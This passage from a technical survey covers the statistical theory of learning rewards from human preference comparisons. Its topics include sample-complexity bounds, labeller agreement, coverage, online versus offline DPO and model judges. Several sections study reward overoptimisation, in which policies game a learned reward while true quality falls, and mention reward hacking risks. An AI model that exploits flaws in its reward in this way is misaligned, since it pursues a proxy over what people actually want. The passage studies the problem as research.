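Evidence that the model fits real comparisons is mixed. Shah and colleagues' results with Mechanical Turk workers generally agreed with the theory, which supports the model indirectly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues consider hidden context almost unavoidable in preference data. A direct test would check whether win rates combine as the model predicts. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time.

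Agreement rates alone cannot show whether labellers make random errors or have different preferences. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers fits the earlier estimate, in which each picks the better response 84% of the time, but it would fit equally well if 84% of labellers always preferred one response and 16% always preferred the other. Asking the same people the same question twice would separate the two explanations, because answers would often change if the errors were random and never change if the preferences were fixed.

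## Do the guarantees hold for language model training?

Up to a constant, the error bound for pairwise comparisons is √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)). The table applies it to a language model with d = 4,096 features, as in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and δ = 0.05. It sets the constant and the coverage coefficient to 1.

| Reward range R | Largest possible loss | Bound with 100,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a bound equal to the largest loss | Comparisons for a bound of 0.1 |
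|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 106,000 | 10.6 million |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 3.7 million | 9.3 billion |

With 100,000 comparisons, both bounds exceed the largest possible loss, so they would hold even for a policy that always gave the worst response. InstructGPT's reward model used only about 33,000 rankings. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, Liu and colleagues list 8,192 features, which doubles the required numbers of comparisons.

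### Why training can work when the bound is empty

An upper bound must hold even for the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions, and real problems may be much easier. The proof allows for estimation noise in all 4,096 directions, but Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to lie on a surface of much lower dimension. If the compared responses differed in only 50 directions, the bound at R = 1 would be 0.12.

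The proof also applies the sigmoid's smallest slope to every pair. In large samples, the typical error of the MLE in the Σ norm is about √(d / (n × slope)), where the slope is taken at typical reward differences. If the rewards in most pairs differ by about 1, the error after 100,000 comparisons is about 0.46 with 4,096 directions and 0.05 with 50, even if a few pairs differ by much more. Many of these errors don't change which response ranks first, so they don't affect a policy that picks the top response.

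The theory still makes testable predictions. More comparisons should help, but with diminishing returns. A policy that only maximises the fitted reward should eventually do worse than one that stays near well-covered responses. New comparisons of the current policy's responses should be more useful than old comparisons of another policy's responses.

### The assumptions in practice

The linear theory assumes fixed features, but Liu and colleagues note that developers usually train the whole reward model on the comparisons. The *RewardUQ* tests showed that the starting network also matters a great deal.

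The theory also assumes that one of the candidate rewards is correct. Testing this requires a labeller that researchers can query without limit. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and used it as the reference labeller. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 21,800 story pairs labelled by the reference. Among judges that output a verdict without written reasoning, larger ones produced better 4-billion-parameter policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. This suggests that the smaller judges did not fully capture the reference's preferences, though more training data might also have closed the gap.

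Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues found them so highly correlated that InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass over a shuffled dataset of all the pairs. They solved the problem by processing all pairs from a ranking together.

Agreement between labellers varies by project. It was 72.6% among InstructGPT's training labellers and 77.3% among a separate group who supplied no training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, 63% agreement would mean that each person picks the better response about 75% of the time.

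Cross-validation gives some evidence of whether labellers have lasting differences in preference. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to these labellers. But the labellers had all passed the same selection process and followed the same instructions, so a wider population might disagree more.

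The coverage assumption fails most clearly, at least when coverage is measured by probabilities. As in the analysis of χPO, moving away from the reference policy can multiply the reward model's root-mean-square error by √C(π), which is at least exp(KL/2) by Jensen's inequality. In the summarisation experiments described earlier, the KL divergence was 9.2 for PPO with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty, and 44.9 for the smaller DPO model. The factor is therefore at least 100 for PPO and 5.6 billion for DPO. A reward model can still be accurate on these responses if their features resemble those of compared responses. The coefficient Λ for linear rewards accounts for this resemblance, but a ratio of probabilities does not.

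Finally, the theorems describe the exact minimiser of a loss, while real training stops at an approximation that depends on the method. Before training, Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference on 60.0% of pairs. Agreement rose to 60.7% with training on the judge's own successful reasoning, 64.7% with imitation of a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% with reinforcement learning.

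### Overoptimisation of learned rewards

Overoptimisation occurs when the fitted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its answers and optimised against them. One method was best-of-N, which generates N responses and picks the one with the highest fitted reward. If D is the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

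√D × (a − b√D),

where a and b depend on the reward model.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at D = 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 responses, and falls back to zero at D = 16. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the pattern varied smoothly with reward model size and depended only weakly on policy size, although Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. Zhu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for their theorem on the failure of greedy policies.

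The effect of the number of comparisons was less clear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each response's reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. They prove that after n comparisons, a policy with KL divergence of at most D can gain no more than

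σ × √(2 × min(D, log(1 + 2pn))).

The limit from D arises because a small change in the policy can raise the average reward by only a limited amount. The limit from n arises because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to a new prompt. The best of these is typically no more than σ√(2 log(2pn)) above average.

With σ = 1, p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit from the data is 3.6. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.2. The KL divergence needed to reach these limits rises from 6.4 to 8.7. Developers should therefore let the policy move further from the reference as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number collected.

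To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the labeller and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on n comparisons, with n ranging from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated best-of-N on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward across N. A straight line in √(log n) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak with noiseless labels, and about 95% to 96% with Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log n, 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n.

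These results show strongly diminishing returns but do not establish the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, the statistical tests could not distinguish √(log n) from log n. All four functions grow without limit, so the comparison did not include a curve that levels off as the estimation error falls at a rate of 1/√n. In the mathematical model, comparisons give no information about responses that were not compared. Every test response was of this kind, so the measured gains came from the network's ability to generalise, which the mathematical model represents only through p.

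Raychev and colleagues measured overoptimisation during policy training. In each step of online DPO, the policy generated two stories per prompt and a judge chose between them. The reference labeller then compared saved versions of the policy, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry rewards on a different scale. With the trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. With an untrained judge of the same kind, the policy's rating was 542 at step 460, so the trained judge had lost its advantage by then.

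Greater accuracy on fixed story pairs did not reliably lead to a better policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict led to higher peak policy performance in seven of eight matched settings. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than their later, more accurate versions. This fits the theory, in which errors on the fixed pairs matter less than errors on the responses the policy moves towards.

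However, the reference labeller also gave verdicts without reasoning and learned by the same supervised method as the verdict-only judges. Those judges may therefore share some of its errors, which would favour them in this test. A small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide is stronger than the evidence for avoiding judges that reason.

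Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which DPO and related methods also deteriorated at high KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Updating a reward model with new human comparisons slows the deterioration, but each round helps less than the last.

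### Online and offline training compared

Yunhao Tang and colleagues tested the advantage of online training in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024). According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they used IPO in both settings so that the loss function would not explain the difference. Online training had higher win rates, and the gap remained with other loss functions and larger models. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing good responses. Raychev and colleagues later found a similar mismatch between judging and training.

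Better coverage is one explanation, and Kim and colleagues' theory of on-policy DPO supports it. But Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, show that coverage is probably not the only cause. They compared offline DPO with an iterative version that started from the same labels:

1. Fit a separate preference model to the fixed comparisons.
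2. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt.
3. Use the preference model to pick the best and worst responses.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO, then repeat from step 2.

After three rounds, the iterative version did better with both policy sizes, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model provided the original labels and the final evaluation. The preference model was trained only on the original comparisons, so its labels for new responses could not add any information about the labeller, and the gain must have come from better use of the same information.

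Zhang and colleagues found that the separate preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and was also more accurate on newly generated responses. They trained a policy offline on the preference model's probabilities. If the preference model gives a response a 70% chance of winning, for example, the training target is 0.7 instead of a win or a loss. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO and reduced training time by about 42%.

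The result does not contradict coverage theory, because iterative DPO with a frozen preference model is not online learning in the theory's sense. The theorems assume that new labels come from the labeller whose preferences define the true reward. Kim and colleagues' experiments did obtain new labels in each round.

*Align2Speak* (2025) reports that online training outperformed offline training in speech synthesis. With a 380-million-parameter model, offline DPO reduced the character error rate from 2.68 to 0.89, while online GRPO reduced it to 0.56. The uncertainty ranges for 0.89 and 0.56 overlap, but GRPO was clearly better at matching the speaker's voice. When a technique that guides generation was added, the error rates were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.53. GRPO also used numerical rewards, while DPO used preferences, so online data may explain only part of the difference.

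### Bounds for the pipeline as developers run it

Most theorems treat the KL penalty as an exact average. In practice, developers estimate it from the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of sampled responses, and often clip extreme values to stabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, include both steps in their analysis. For a given policy, they bound the gap between the objective measured on a sample and the true penalised objective. With n prompts, m responses to each and log-ratios clipped to between −t and t, the bound is the sum of three terms:

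- sampling error: (1 + 2βt) × (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm)));
- reward error: √C(π) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution;
- clipping error: β times the average amount by which the size of a log-ratio exceeds t.

The first term can be small at practical scale. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.067. The theorem for policies chosen after seeing the data increases this term to account for the choice. Picking the best of 47 saved versions raises it only to 0.095, provided the versions did not depend on the evaluation prompts.

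The reward error is much harder to control. With a KL divergence of 9.2 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the second term is at least 10. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no useful information about whether the policy is good, though it does about sampling. The bound also covers only how accurately developers can measure a policy's objective, so it doesn't show how close the policy is to the best one.

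The theory leads to a rule for clipping. A lower limit t reduces sampling noise but changes the objective in a way that does not shrink with more data. In the example, the bound is smallest when t clips about 4% of the log-ratios. With only 1,000 prompts, that share rises to 14%. Tang and colleagues warn that the rule is a heuristic when t is chosen from the same sample, because the theorem assumes a fixed t.

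They also study how to divide a sampling budget between prompts and responses. If every response takes the same compute and prompts add none, one response per prompt gives the smallest bound. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt are best. These results apply to estimating the objective, not to methods such as GRPO that need a group of responses to each prompt.

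Kang uses an exponential bound to explain why greedy methods work, but the bound's constants can also be very large. Suppose labellers make pairwise comparisons, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and any reward function that picks a wrong response has a prediction loss at least 0.01 above the minimum. Each halving of the bound then takes another 6.4 million comparisons.

His simulation used six actions, five-dimensional contexts and a problem selected to have a gap of at least 0.2 between the best two actions. An exponential curve fitted the fall in loss better than a 1/n curve, with an R² of 0.875 versus 0.656. This supports the basic idea, but only for a small problem with a clear best action. The fitted reward class also included a reward of zero for every action, which violates the theorem's assumption that every candidate reward has a gap.

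### Where developers still use comparisons

In reports from 2025, developers used checkable rewards where they could and preferences for tasks without a clear right answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used automatic rules to reward correct solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems, but used reward models based on human preferences for general requests. It trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, without a neural reward model, partly because of the risk of reward hacking. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar mix of automatic rules, comparison with reference answers and a reward model trained on human preferences.

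Model judges have replaced some human labellers on open-ended tasks. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI combined checkable rewards with judgments from the language model itself, which compared pairs of its own responses using written criteria. Human preferences still matter in such systems because people write the criteria and choose the judge's training data.

With a checkable reward, the learner receives a number, so it needs no link function and the factor 1/γ disappears. Several of the fast rates for KL-penalised learning already assume numerical rewards, so they apply more directly. The learner still needs to find good responses, and a test that accepts a wrong solution can reward the wrong behaviour.

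The estimation guarantees can still hold with a model judge, but the reward being estimated is then the judge's. A model judge also makes it affordable to collect millions of comparisons, including the 10.6 million in the first table. But its answers must still follow the assumed preference model, and they don't if it always gives the same verdict on a pair.

Common ways of handling verdicts can also change the estimated rewards. Raychev and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and dropped pairs with contradictory verdicts. If a judge picks the better response 73% of the time, independently in each order, this rule drops 39% of the pairs, and the better response wins 88% of the rest. A Bradley-Terry fit to the remaining pairs then estimates a reward difference of 2 instead of 1. For DPO, doubling all reward differences has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

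A guarantee about the judge's reward does not ensure that people would prefer the resulting policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the reference labeller agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs, and the trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference labeller on 83.2%. If their errors were independent, the judge would agree with the votes on about 69% of pairs. More verdicts from the same judge would bring the policy closer to the judge's preferences but would not correct the judge's disagreements with the votes. Agreement could also be lower on stories the trained policy writes, since both measured rates come from stories written by people.
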